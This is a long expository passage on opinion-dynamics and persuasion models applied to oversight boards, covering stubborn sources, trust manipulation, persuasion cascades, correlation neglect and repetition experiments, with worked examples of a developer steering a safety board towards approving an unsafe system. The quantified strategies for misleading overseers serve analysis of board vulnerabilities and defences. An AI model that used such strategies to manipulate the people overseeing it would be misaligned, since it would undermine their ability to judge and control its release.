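Most boards hear from people who want different outcomes. If a developer and a critic each brief members once, before the discussion starts, the consensus moves by the sum of their effects. When the developer lowers the chair's estimate by 8 points and the critic raises it by 8, the board reaches 17.5 per cent, as it would have without them. If the critic instead raises an ordinary member's estimate by 8 points, the consensus falls by 3 points. Each side's best target doesn't depend on what the other does, provided that each side cares only about how far the consensus moves and neither affects the other's costs.

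Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, describe an earlier model of this kind by Christia and colleagues, in which several persuaders with limited budgets change people's starting opinions before the group begins averaging. They note that a computer can efficiently find the game's equilibria, which are sets of choices where no persuader would gain by changing only their own choice.

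The outcome is quite different if persuaders talk throughout the discussion. *Opinion formation and targeting when persuaders have extreme and centrist opinions* (Rusinowska and Taalaibekova, 2018) analyses a game with three persuaders, two at opposite extremes and one halfway between them. Each picks one member of a network, who then gives that persuader part of their own attention in every round. Each persuader wants the group's average opinion to end as close as possible to his own position. Because the persuaders repeat their positions forever and never change them, the members' starting opinions have no effect on the long-run result.

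If all three persuaders pick the same member, the group settles on the average of their positions, weighted by their strength. Suppose a developer insists that the failure rate is zero, a critic insists on 40 per cent and a third party on 20, and the developer is twice as strong as each of the others. The group settles at 15 per cent. Without the third party, it would have settled at about 13. In this model, a persuader midway between the other two always moves the consensus towards the weaker one.

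Rusinowska and Taalaibekova then worked out when it is an equilibrium for three equally strong persuaders to choose the same person. If the persuaders are very weak, that person must be at least as easy to influence as anyone else. People who listen to few others tend to be easier to influence, because a new voice has less competition. If the persuaders are very strong, the target must be central, meaning that his influence relative to any other member is at least twice that member's influence relative to him. The person at the centre of a star network meets both conditions. In a ring, no shared target is an equilibrium. If one persuader is much stronger than the others, the weaker ones need to choose at random to have some chance of being the only persuader a member hears.

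In such an equilibrium, each persuader is doing as well as it can given what the others do, but the members' own evidence no longer affects where the board settles, so the result isn't a sign of a fair debate. If the developer and the critic are equally strong and both target the chair, the board settles at 20 per cent whether the true rate is 5 or 35 per cent. The model takes the persuaders' positions as given, but if they could choose what to claim, each would have a reason to exaggerate, since the board ends up between them. Hearing both sides protects a board better if each side speaks once and members then discuss their own evidence, though even then the side with more resources or the better target has an advantage.

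In Tumu and colleagues' Social Influence Game, any number of persuaders split fixed budgets of influence among the members, and the influence again applies in every round. The researchers calculated how a persuader should spend its budget in 100 random networks of 100 people. The calculated plan gave most of the budget to the tenth of people with the highest eigenvector centrality and little to the rest. This plan scored 0.50 on the researchers' measure of success, compared with 0.42 for a plan that spent in proportion to centrality.

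In another example, a single go-between linked a close-knit group of five people to a close-knit group of three. The persuader did best by spending most of the budget on the larger group and the rest on the member of the smaller group who talked to the go-between. The go-between received nothing, even though all communication between the groups passed through that person.

The opponents in these tests spent their budgets at random, so the plans exploit careless rivals and are not an equilibrium. Against a rival who also plans carefully, concentrating on a few people may not be best. Rusinowska and Taalaibekova mention a model of election campaigns in which two opposing parties, in equilibrium, spend on each voter in proportion to that voter's eigenvector centrality. Tumu and colleagues found that careful targeting gained less when every persuader had a large budget, because the rivals' random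 spending then made up more of the influence on the group.

### Changing whom members trust

A persuader can change whom members listen to instead of directly changing their opinions on the question. Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Trust and Manipulation in Social Networks*, added this possibility to the DeGroot model. A member who spends effort α on a colleague adds α to the weight the colleague puts on him. The colleague then divides all her weights by 1 + α, so that they still sum to one.

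Suppose a member of the five-person board puts an effort of 1/4 into persuading the chair. The weight the chair puts on him rises from 1/8 to 3/10, while her weight on herself falls to 4/10 and her weight on each of the others to 1/10. His influence weight more than doubles, from 1/8 to 3/11. If his estimate is 30 per cent, the board's consensus rises from 17.5 to about 19.1 per cent, even though no member's initial estimate has changed.

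Förster and colleagues prove that the manipulator always gains influence this way if he and his target belong to a group in which everyone can reach everyone else. The manipulated member may gain influence too. In their example, member 1 gives half his attention to member 3, and member 3 gives half of hers to member 2, who does not listen to her. If member 1 spends an effort of 1 on member 3, his influence weight rises from 38 to 44 per cent. Hers rises from 21 to 23 per cent, because she now puts more trust in member 1, who listens to her and has more influence than before. Member 2, who took no part, falls from 40 to 33 per cent.

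A board therefore can't rely on the manipulated member to object, since she may find that colleagues adopt her views more often than before. The change can also outlast the decision that prompted it, because she will carry the new weights into later discussions. A developer that expects to seek many approvals may gain more by winning the chair's trust once than by changing her estimate each time.

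Förster and colleagues find that manipulating others to gain their trust can make the group's consensus more accurate if it takes substantial effort and shifts influence from members whose evidence the group had overrated to those whose evidence it had underrated. The danger is greatest when someone can manipulate others with little effort, because that person may gain influence regardless of what he knows.

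### Persuading a rational committee

In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) show that seeding can work even on a committee whose members reason perfectly. In their model, a sponsor wants the committee to approve a project. Each member will gain G if the project suits her and lose L if it doesn't, but she doesn't know which. The sponsor has an honest report that he can give to any member he chooses. A member who reads it spends time and effort worth c and learns for certain whether the project suits her.

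A member deciding alone without the report will approve if she thinks the chance of a gain is at least L/(G + L). If she is offered the report, she will read it when that chance is between c/G and 1 − c/L. Below that range she refuses without reading it, and above it she approves without reading it. If G and L are both 10 and reading costs 1, she approves without the report at 50 per cent or more, and is willing to read it if offered between 10 and 90 per cent.

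Suppose two overseers must both approve a release. The first thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it meets her standard. The second has a stricter standard and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the release meets it. Any release that satisfies the second would also satisfy the first. Without more information, the second will refuse. The release's sponsor gives a report on it only to the first overseer. If she reads it and approves, the second raises her estimate to 40/60, or 67 per cent, and approves without reading the report. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The sponsor succeeds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if he gives the report to the second overseer instead.

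The second overseer is right to follow the first, because her expected gain is 2 and refusing would give her nothing. But she would have gained 3 on average by reading the report herself, and a third of the releases approved this way fail her standard. The sponsor does better because he chose who read the report, even though he told no lies and nobody counted anything twice.

The sponsor needs a first reader who is favourable, but not too favourable. If the first overseer's confidence were 85 per cent instead of 60, her approval would raise the second's estimate only to 47 per cent, which is too low. At 95 per cent, she would approve without reading the report, so the second overseer would learn nothing from her approval. In both cases the sponsor would have to give the report to the second overseer, and the chance of approval would drop to 40 per cent.

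A lobbying guide described by Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008) names fence-sitters as the key targets, and the magazine treats *Consensus Building* as support for this advice. The paper's advice is more specific, and the best target need not be the person whose vote is in doubt. Suppose a board of five needs three votes, and its members estimate their chances of gaining from a release at 95, 70, 40, 30 and 10 per cent. Their standards are again ordered, so a release that satisfies one member also satisfies everyone more favourable. The third member has the deciding vote. If everyone can see who reads the report, the sponsor should give it to the second member, whose approval would raise the third's estimate to 57 per cent. The sponsor then succeeds 70 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if the report goes to the third member.

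Cascades depend on members having related interests. If one member's approval is no evidence about whether the project suits another, the sponsor has to persuade each reluctant member separately. If their interests are only loosely related, the sponsor may have to inform several members in turn before the rest will follow. This resembles threshold adoption, except that the threshold comes from members correctly inferring what they can from each approval.

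The sponsor can sometimes do better still by hiding who has read the report. Suppose both overseers on a committee of two put their chance of a gain at 40 per cent, and learning that the project benefits one would raise the other's estimate to 70. If the sponsor openly gives the report to one of them, it wins approval 40 per cent of the time. Instead, the sponsor can commit to a secret lottery that gives the report to one overseer, picked at random, 71 per cent of the time and otherwise to nobody. An overseer who doesn't receive it thinks her colleague has probably read it, and is just willing to approve. The sponsor then wins approval 57 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases neither overseer has read the report. As Caillaud and Tirole point out, the scheme fails if the members tell each other before the vote that they have been asked to approve without reading.

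## Can one source that never changes its mind carry the whole group?

A persuader who briefs a board once can shift its consensus only as far as the listeners' influence weights allow. One who stays in the discussion and repeats the same figure in every round can shift it much further. Such a persuader is a fixed source, a voice that never changes its position (the literature says "stubborn agent"). It could be a developer's representative who attends every meeting, or a member who made up his mind beforehand. Some averaging rules resist a fixed source, but the DeGroot rule does not. If there is only one fixed source and every member hears it, directly or through colleagues, the whole board eventually adopts its position, and the attention members give it affects only how long this takes.

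### How fast the gap closes

Suppose a fixed source tells the original five-member board in every round that the failure rate is zero. Each member gives the source 0.1 of their attention and reduces all their other weights by a tenth. Call the distance between a member's opinion and the source's position that member's gap. Since weights sum to one, each new gap is a weighted average of everyone's current gaps, and the source's gap is always zero, so each round leaves a member's gap a tenth smaller than discussion among the members alone would have. Without the source, the chair's estimate would go to 17.5 per cent and stay there. With it, her estimate goes to 15.75, 14.2 and then 12.8 per cent. After ten rounds, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the 17.5-point gap remains, and the whole board is at about 6 per cent.

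To write this in general form, separate the source from the ordinary members, as *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019) does. The members' gaps then follow

d(t+1) = Q d(t),

where Q holds only the weights that members put on one another and themselves. *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media* (2025) gives the condition for opinions to settle when such a source is present: the largest eigenvalue of Q, in absolute size, must be below one. That eigenvalue is also the factor by which the gap shrinks per round in the long run, here 0.9. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) puts the result in terms of who listens to whom. A lone stubborn agent whose influence reaches everyone brings the group to a consensus, and since that agent never moves, the consensus has to be the agent's own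 position.

The source can move the whole board even if only one member listens to it. If only the chair listens, giving the source a weight of 0.2, the long-run factor is again 0.9. If only one ordinary member listens, with the same weight, the factor is about 0.978. The table shows how much of the gap remains at these rates.

| Who listens to the source | Factor per round | After 3 rounds | After 10 | After 30 |
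|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with 0.1 | 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| Only the chair, with 0.2 | 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| One ordinary member, with 0.2 | 0.978 | 94% | 80% | 52% |

Multiplying each listener's influence weight by the attention he gives the source, then adding up the results, gives roughly these rates. The chair contributes 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1. The ordinary member contributes 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.025. This is slightly more than the true loss of 0.022 per round because he moves towards the source ahead of his colleagues, so he has a smaller gap left to close.

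A board that holds a few meetings and then votes will therefore stop far short of the source's position. Whether that protects it depends on how close it was to approving at the start. If it approves once its average estimate is 15 per cent or lower, it reaches that level in the second round when everyone listens to the source, in the third when only the chair does, and in the sixth or seventh when only one ordinary member does. Members who exchange views by email may also go through several rounds between meetings.

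### Two fixed sources

A second fixed source at a different position makes the group's disagreement permanent. Suppose the developer's representative insists on zero and has 0.2 of the chair's attention, while a critic insists on 40 per cent and has 0.2 of one ordinary member's. The chair and the three members who hear neither source directly settle at 5.7 per cent, and the critic's listener settles at 17.1. Their starting estimates don't affect these figures. The same is true in Rusinowska and Taalaibekova's game, but there the persuaders shared a target, so the group agreed. Here four of the board's five members end up much closer to the developer's position than to the critic's, because the developer has the better-placed listener.

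Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2013), in *Opinion Fluctuations and Disagreement in Social Networks*, studied a version in which people meet at random instead of all averaging at once. When the stubborn agents disagree, everyone else's opinions stay apart and keep fluctuating, since a person's view depends partly on whom he met last. On a board in this position, a persuader who can arrange for the vote to follow his own presentation gains an advantage that further discussion would not have given him.

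### Members who hold on to their first opinion

Overseers may also resist a fixed source by continuing to give weight to their first opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard extension of DeGroot's, each member's first opinion enters the average again in every round, so it acts as a small fixed source of his own.

Suppose each member of the board puts a weight of 0.2 on his own first estimate and 0.1 on the source at zero, and divides the remaining 0.7 in the usual proportions. The board's average, weighted by influence, now falls from 17.5 to 11.7 per cent and stops. It moves a third of the way to zero because the source has a third of the combined weight on fixed positions, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2). The members end at 10.2, 11.6 and 14.7 per cent, depending on where they started.

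Keeping some weight on first estimates protects a board much better against a long campaign than against a short one. After two rounds the weighted average is 14.5 per cent, compared with 14.2 if members had kept none. Opinions also settle sooner, because the long-run factor is now 0.7. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) finds more generally that making a member more stubborn can speed up convergence, so a board whose opinions settle quickly may simply have members who no longer listen to the others.

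Members can also lie about their first opinions. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2026) lets any subset of a Friedkin–Johnsen group act on a false first opinion. Each strategic member wants his final opinion to be close to both his true opinion and the opinions of the people around him, and he chooses the false opinion that best achieves this. The strategic members may have conflicting aims.

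Suppose one person estimates a failure rate of 10 per cent and another estimates 30, and each gives equal weight to his own first opinion and to what the other currently says. If both are honest, they settle at 16.7 and 23.3. If only the second misreports, his best choice is to act as if his estimate were 34, and they settle at 18 and 26. If both misreport, they claim 5 and 35 and settle at 15 and 25, which leaves both worse off by their own standards than if they had been honest. The midpoint is still 20, but their final disagreement grows from 6.7 points to 10.

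Jalan and Papachristou define the price of misreporting as the group's total cost under misreporting divided by its total cost under honesty. In the example it is about 1.4. They also simulated strategic members on networks from Twitter, Reddit and political blogs, and report that misreporting by the most central 1 per cent could change the outcome by several orders of magnitude. Manipulation usually did less damage when people gave more weight to their own opinions. A board's losses should be smaller, because a failure rate must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, whereas members in their model can claim any number.

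Jalan and Papachristou also propose a test for detecting misreporting. Someone who knows the network and the final opinions can calculate the first opinions that would have produced them, then check whether the average of those first opinions differs from the average expected from past data. The test made no errors in their simulations, but the tester knew the network and the true average exactly. On a board of five, the test would have very little data. It would also miss the pair above, because their false opinions have the same average as their true ones.

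### Members who know the truth

If a fixed source can mislead a group, a member who knows the truth and never changes their mind should be able to protect the group. In *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2022) worked out when this succeeds. In their model, a principal such as a firm or government wants people to take one action whatever the truth is. Everyone receives a stream of news that is informative on average. For a fixed cost per person, the principal can add misleading items to anyone's news, enough that the person would reach the wrong conclusion from the news alone. The targets can't tell these items from the rest.

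Most people in the model are naive. They take their news at face value, give it a weight θ, and give the remaining weight to the beliefs of the people they listen to. The others know the truth from the start. In an earlier version of the model, in *Reputation and Manipulation in Social Networks* (Siderius, Mostagir and Ozdaglar, 2019), these people were Bayesians who had to work out what kind of principal they faced. They could do this by correctly interpreting their naive neighbours' beliefs, even when their own experience was uninformative. From then on, they behaved like fixed sources of the truth.

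A person is manipulated if she takes the wrong action when the principal interferes but would have taken the right one otherwise. A network is impervious if the principal's best strategy manipulates nobody. To check, Mostagir and colleagues calculate each naive person's long-run belief in the false answer:

wrong belief = θ × (1 if targeted, 0 if not) + weighted sum of the wrong beliefs of those she listens to.

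For those who know the truth, the wrong belief is always zero.

Suppose a system is unsafe and its developer feeds misleading evidence to every naive member of the board. Each naive member gives equal weight to every member and to their own news. The naive members end up 50 per cent sure that the system is safe if the board has one informed member, 33 per cent sure if it has two, and 25 per cent sure if it has three, whatever the size of the board. Informed members don't bring the group all the way to the truth because the developer's evidence keeps arriving and acts as an opposing fixed source. If members approve whenever they are more than 40 per cent sure of safety, the board needs two informed members to block the system. If they must be 90 per cent sure, one is enough, so a stricter standard of proof also protects the board.

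In dense networks, where influence passes easily between any two people, a fixed number of informed people is enough to protect the group however large it grows, and they can sit anywhere. Sparse networks are much harder to protect. Suppose the head of a reporting line knows the truth, and everyone below gives half their weight to the person ahead and half to their own news. The beliefs of the next four people are then 50, 75, 88 and 94 per cent wrong. A long line therefore needs informed people at regular intervals.

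Mostagir and colleagues also found that the weight people put on their own news can have an unexpected effect. Suppose a five-member board has one informed member and four naive ones. The naive members put some weight on their own news and divide the rest equally among all five members, including themselves. They approve if they are more than 25 per cent sure of safety. Briefing a member costs the developer 1.2 times what that member's approval is worth.

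| Weight on own news | Belief in safety if all four naive members are briefed | Belief of the fourth if only three are | Developer's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 12% | Wins nobody |
| 30% | 68% | 29% | Wins four for the price of three |
| 80% | 95% | 11% | Must pay for all four, so gives up |

When members give their own news 5 per cent of the weight, the informed member dominates the discussion. At 80 per cent, members hardly learn from one another, so the developer can't rely on them to spread its message. Only the board between these two is worth manipulating, but that holds only if briefings are expensive. A developer with a valuable product can usually afford one more briefing, and then the board that trusts its own news most is the easiest to mislead.

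Much here depends on the assumption that informed members are right. They protect the group because they never change their minds, but a confident expert who is mistaken would pull it towards the error just as steadily. A real board can't easily tell an informed member from a mistaken expert, since both ignore contrary evidence.

### When informed members don't help

A correct expert protects mainly the people who hear him directly. On the earlier board of one expert and four naive members, the developer briefs all four naive members. They listen to each other, but only one of them also listens to the expert. If each naive member gives equal weight to the briefing and to each person they hear, the one who hears the expert ends up 71 per cent sure of safety and the other three 86 per cent. Adding a second expert who talks only to that same listener lowers these figures to 56 and 78 per cent.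 Letting all four hear the first expert instead would help more, lowering them all to 50 per cent.

Mostagir and Siderius extended this to large societies in *Social Inequality and the Spread of Misinformation*, where some communities have more informed people than others. In one of their examples, a small privileged community with an eighth of the population has three informed people, a large one with three-quarters has one, and another small one has none. The principal can target everybody for free. As people talk more within their own community, the two less privileged communities are manipulated first. If they do so even more, the privileged community is manipulated too, even though its members have more contact with informed people, because they still take most of their beliefs from the large community, which has lost access to the privileged community's experts. An expert subcommittee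 that keeps to itself could face the same problem if its members also spend most of their time with colleagues who rely on the developer.

When misinformation costs nothing and communities are equal in size, spreading informed members evenly is the safest arrangement, provided that some arrangement can protect everyone. But partial improvements can backfire. With at least three such communities, some intermediate level of inequality is at least as bad as a more extreme one, and sometimes worse, because new links can carry misinformation into a group that isolation had protected.

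When targeting is costly, even a completely equal split of informed people between communities can be a mistake. Mostagir and Siderius simulated 1,000 people in two equal communities, with 100 informed people between them. Over a range of moderate costs, the principal manipulated everyone else when the informed people were split evenly, but manipulated no one when the split was uneven enough. With the uneven split, the principal couldn't win over the better-informed community, and the other one wasn't worth the expense. As with the weight on news, this protection is less likely when the developer has a large budget.

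### Do people stop listening to a source that never updates?

The obvious objection to these results is that a representative who gives the same figure after every new test will soon seem biased or uninformed, and members will pay less attention to him. The DeGroot model rules this out because the weights members place on one another's opinions are fixed.

If attention falls fast enough, the source can no longer bring the whole board to its view. Suppose all members begin by giving it 0.1 of their attention and reduce this by a fifth in each round. About 60 per cent of the gap between the board and the source then remains permanently, and the board stops at around 10.5 per cent instead of falling to zero. If attention falls more slowly, to 0.1 divided by the round number, the board still converges to the source's view, but takes more than 500 rounds to close half the gap. The outcome depends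 on whether the total attention the source receives over all future rounds is finite. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) examines a related case, in which members grow more stubborn with time, and which rates of growth still allow their opinions to converge.

However, people can discount a source only for faults they discover. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), trust is a score that falls when the receiver catches a false report, rises when the sender admits bad news, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose members have a 10 per cent chance of catching each false report, and lose a fifth of their trust when they do. Trust then falls by an average of 2 per cent per false report. If attention starts at 0.1 and falls at this rate, 38 per cent of the gap remains after ten rounds, only slightly more than the 35 per cent that remains when trust never falls. Because oversight boards get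 so little feedback, their trust could fall just as slowly. A persuader that occasionally admits a fault could even gain trust.

*Regimes of Influence under Trust-Distrust Gating* (2026) models a sharper reaction. A member can trust and distrust the same source at once, and the source influences him only if his trust sufficiently outweighs his distrust and the two don't conflict too much. A member can therefore shut out a suspect source completely, but only for himself. If four members of the board stop listening and one ordinary member still gives the source a weight of 0.2, the board still moves towards the same end, but slowly, as in the last row of the first table. To prevent this, the four would also have to discount their colleague, who may be sincere and whom they have no particular reason to doubt.

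Mostagir and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they let naive members share both their beliefs and their suspicions about the news. A suspicious member puts less weight on her own news and more on her colleagues. When briefings cost the developer almost nothing, more suspicion always brings beliefs closer to the truth. When briefings are expensive, more suspicion can move beliefs further from the truth, as it would for the board in the second table if its members cut the weight on their own news from 80 per cent to 30. A very suspicious member can still be manipulated if her colleagues are more trusting, because the evidence she rejected in her own briefing comes back to her as their opinion.

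## How can one source be made to look like many?

Suppose five overseers read the same report on a system's safety, and it moves each of them from 50 to 60 per cent confident that the system is safe. A sixth overseer, who has not read the report, asks the other five for their opinions. Their answers all rest on one piece of evidence, so she should also end up at 60 per cent, as she would if she averaged them. But if she treats the answers as independent evidence, each one multiplies her odds by 1.5, and all five together take her from even odds to 7.6 to one. She is then 88 per cent sure that the system is safe, although nobody has told her anything false.

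The sixth overseer should be 88 per cent confident in the opinion the five share if they read five independent reports, but only 69 per cent confident if they read two independent reports between them. She hears the same five opinions in every case, so she can't tell which figure is right unless she finds out how many reports there were. A persuader who decides which reports reach which members can exploit this to create manufactured consensus, which is agreement, real or apparent, that a persuader has produced and that doesn't reflect independent judgements.

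### The full manipulation theorem

In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (2022), Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin worked out how much a persuader can gain from someone who makes this mistake. In their model, a persuader supplies one receiver with m reports (called signals in the paper). The persuader commits in advance to a joint distribution, which sets how likely each combination of reports is in each state of the world. The receiver knows exactly how reliable each report is by itself, and her only mistake is to neglect the correlation between them.

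She starts with a prior belief p(ω) in each state ω. If report i alone would bring her belief in that state to μᵢ(ω), then her belief after all m reports is proportional to

μ₁(ω) × μ₂(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) / p(ω)^(m−1),

and she scales the results so that her beliefs across all the states sum to one. Each μᵢ already includes the prior, so the product includes it m times, and the division removes all but one of them. For the sixth overseer, the formula gives 0.6⁵/0.5⁴ for a safe system and 0.4⁵/0.5⁴ for an unsafe one, a ratio of 7.6 to one as before. It is the same multiplying rule that Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan studied, except that the beliefs now come from a persuader's reports.

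Levy and colleagues prove that, with enough reports, the persuader can make this receiver believe almost anything. The persuader chooses a target belief for each state of the world, which may be the opposite of the truth. As the number of reports m grows, the probability that the receiver's belief falls within any given distance of the target approaches one in every state. They call this full manipulation.

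In their main example, an overseer starts at even odds that a system is safe. She approves it if she becomes at least two-thirds sure it is safe, refuses it if she falls to one-third or lower, and otherwise takes a middle course, such as ordering more tests. The persuader wants her to approve unsafe systems and refuse safe ones. This aim is particularly difficult, and few real persuaders have it, but it is a good test of how far someone can mislead her with reports that each lean towards the truth.

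With a single report, the persuader misleads the overseer a third of the time. She interprets one report correctly, so a report that makes her two-thirds sure must be right two-thirds of the time and wrong the other third.

If the persuader has two reports that always agree, each can be weaker. A report that is right 59 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 1.41, so two of them double the odds, which is enough to make her two-thirds sure. The reports now mislead her 41 per cent of the time, because when one is wrong, so is the other.

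With more identical reports, the persuader can mislead her more often, but never more than half the time. Ten would mislead her 48 per cent of the time. Reports that always agree amount to a single message, and a favourable message can raise her confidence only if it is more likely when the system is safe than when it is unsafe. The message must therefore be right more often than it is wrong.

To do better, the persuader has to let some of the reports disagree. Suppose there are three reports on each system, each right two-thirds of the time, so that an average of one report per system is wrong. Two wrong reports and one right one are enough to mislead the overseer, because the right report cancels one of the wrong ones and leaves her believing what she would after a single wrong report. The persuader can therefore mislead her about half of the systems, rather than the third that would be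 possible if all three reports had to be wrong, and give her three right reports about the other half. She then becomes 89 per cent sure of the truth about those systems, which is no worse for the persuader than if she had been 67 per cent sure.

| Reports | How often each is right | What misleads her | How often she reaches the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | One wrong | 33% |
| Two identical | 59% | Both wrong | 41% |
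| Three, partly opposed | 67% | Two wrong, one right | 50% |
| Ten, partly opposed | 60% | Six wrong, four right | 67% |

The proof of the theorem uses the same idea with many weak reports. When there are two states, each report is right with probability 1/2 + 1/√m. With 400 reports, each is right 55 per cent of the time, so an average of 180 are wrong. A split of 202 wrong and 198 right leaves the overseer only 31 per cent sure of the truth. If the reports were independent, such an even split would be unlikely whether the system was safe or not, but about twice as likely in the false case as in the true one, and her formula uses only that ratio. The persuader can produce this split for 180/202 of the systems, or 89 per cent.

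None of this would work on an overseer who knew the whole arrangement. When all three reports agree, they are right, and when they split two to one, the majority is wrong, so she would learn the truth every time. An overseer who doesn't know the arrangement may even find a split reassuring, since she might expect a persuader's reports to agree.

### When the persuader only wants approval

A developer seeking approval usually wants the same decision whether or not its system is safe. Levy and colleagues prove that in such cases identical reports are enough for full manipulation, and they illustrate this with a receiver who has two options and initially favors the one the persuader doesn't want.

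Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a system is safe, and will approve it at 50 per cent or more. The developer arranges a test that safe systems always pass and unsafe systems sometimes pass. The overseer then receives several reports of one result and mistakes them for the results of separate tests. The more reports she receives, the weaker the test can be, and the more unsafe systems will pass it. The table shows the best the developer can do.

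| Identical reports | Her belief if she had only one | Share of unsafe systems she approves | Share of all systems she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 65% | 76% |
| 5 | 34% | 84% | 89% |
| 10 | 32% | 92% | 94% |

With ten reports, the test is almost worthless as evidence. An overseer who realised that all ten described the same result would move only from 30 to 32 per cent and refuse, while one who counted them separately would reach 50 per cent and approve. The developer gets most of this benefit from the first five reports, so a persuader with this simpler aim needs far fewer than the hundreds of reports in the earlier example.

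### What the theorem leaves out

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the persuader can use a very large number of reports. With only a few, each report has to be more informative, which leaves the persuader less freedom in how to combine them. The persuader also commits to the whole arrangement beforehand, which lets the receiver rely on each report's stated accuracy. A developer that can withhold an unwelcome report after reading it has made no such commitment, and an overseer who knows this should give the developer's favourable reports less weight.

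The receiver also does not suspect that the reports overlap, whereas in laboratory experiments many people correct for overlap at least partly. Suppose the overseer in the last example treats any ten reports from the developer as worth only three independent ones. The developer can then do no better than with three reports and a fully naive overseer, and the share of unsafe systems she approves falls from 92 to 75 per cent. She is still much worse off than if she had counted the test once.

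Other mistakes in reasoning leave people less open to manipulation than correlation neglect does. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies receivers who distort each new belief, for example by moving only part of the way from their old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. A persuader can gain by giving such people information in several rounds, because their beliefs drift further each time, but he usually can't get everything he wants. In one example, a prosecutor faces a judge who starts with a 25 per cent belief that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can win a conviction at most 62.5 per cent of the time, however many rounds he uses. Against a judge with complete correlation neglect, he could get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

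The theorem covers one receiver, so applying it to a board is an inference. If every member reads the same reports and makes the same mistake, they will all form the same wrong belief before they meet, and averaging their opinions won't change it. A board would do better if even one member noticed the overlap and the others listened to her. The theorem doesn't cover boards whose members see different reports or correct one another.

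It also has only one persuader. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2021), in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, modelled competing political campaigns aimed at voters with correlation neglect. They found that competition pushes voters with extreme views further apart. It improves moderate voters' decisions but also makes them more variable. A critic who also briefs the board might therefore help its undecided members more than its committed ones, although voters don't deliberate as a board does.

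### One voice that sounds like several

Few overseers consciously multiply probabilities, so the theorem is relevant to them only if they give repeated or overlapping opinions some of the weight that independent ones deserve.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested whether an opinion seems more popular when one person repeats it. They told 177 students about a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners who had discussed preserving open land. Some students read one comment in favour. Others read three, either all from the same homeowner or each from a different one. The students then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 57 per cent after one comment, 66 per cent after three from one person and 72 per cent after three from different people.

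In another study, 60 students imagined they were consultants advising a company on whether to hire its chief executive from outside. After one comment in favour, they rated their likelihood of recommending an outside hire at an average of 3.45 out of 7. After three comments, the average was 4.55, whether one employee or three had made them.

Weaver and colleagues report that across their studies, one person repeating an opinion three times had on average 90 per cent of the effect of three people each expressing it once. This probably overstates the power of repetition, because the figure seems to compare average ratings, which were already fairly high after one comment. In the New Jersey study, going from one comment to three raised the estimate by 9 points when the same person made them all, and by 15 when three different people did. Measured that way, repetition had about 60 per cent of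 the effect of real additional support, which is still a lot given that repetition is no evidence of additional support.

The results held when the researchers excluded students who misremembered the number of speakers, so confusion about who said what cannot be the whole explanation. In one study, the extra comments were exact copies of the first and seemed to come from a fault in the email software. Readers who saw the copies still estimated 44 per cent support for the opinion, compared with 38 per cent among those who saw it once. The difference also held among readers who knew they had read copies.

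Weaver and colleagues explain this by familiarity. When people hear an opinion often, it is usually because many people hold it, so they assume a familiar opinion is common, even when they know it came from one speaker. In line with this, students who had read three comments from the same homeowner were quicker to recognise words related to the topic, and those who recognised them fastest tended to give higher estimates of support.

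Knowing the group beforehand protected people from being swayed by repetition, at least for a while. When the opinion came from a member of an invented Belgian party, repetition raised estimates of support within the party from 43 to 63 per cent. When it came from a member of the US Republican Party, whose usual position the students knew, repetition had no significant effect. But in a study on an issue at the students' own university, repetition did sway students who spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article before giving their estimates, though not those who gave them immediately. Overseers often vote days or weeks after a briefing, when they may remember the claim better than who made it.

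These studies measured what people thought others believed, which may differ from what they believed themselves. Weaver and colleagues mention a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments from one student were no more persuasive than a single argument. Repetition may therefore leave an overseer's own view of a system unchanged but convince her that most of her colleagues want to approve it. That could still affect the decision if she doesn't want to be the only one to object.

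### Many voices that share a source

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) examines the opposite arrangement, in which several people express an opinion but all rely on the same source. It reports five online experiments with 240 participants each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

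The table shows how many points higher the average rating was than in the third group.

| Topic and set-up | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with participants identifying the sources before giving their rating | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, among those who had just said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
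| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first three rows, four articles that shared one source were almost as persuasive as four with separate sources, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Most participants could identify which experts the articles had cited, so they had noticed the repetition. Asking about the sources first may have led people to discount the shared source a little. When the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, people gave the shared source less weight, and a repeat of the experiment found the same result.

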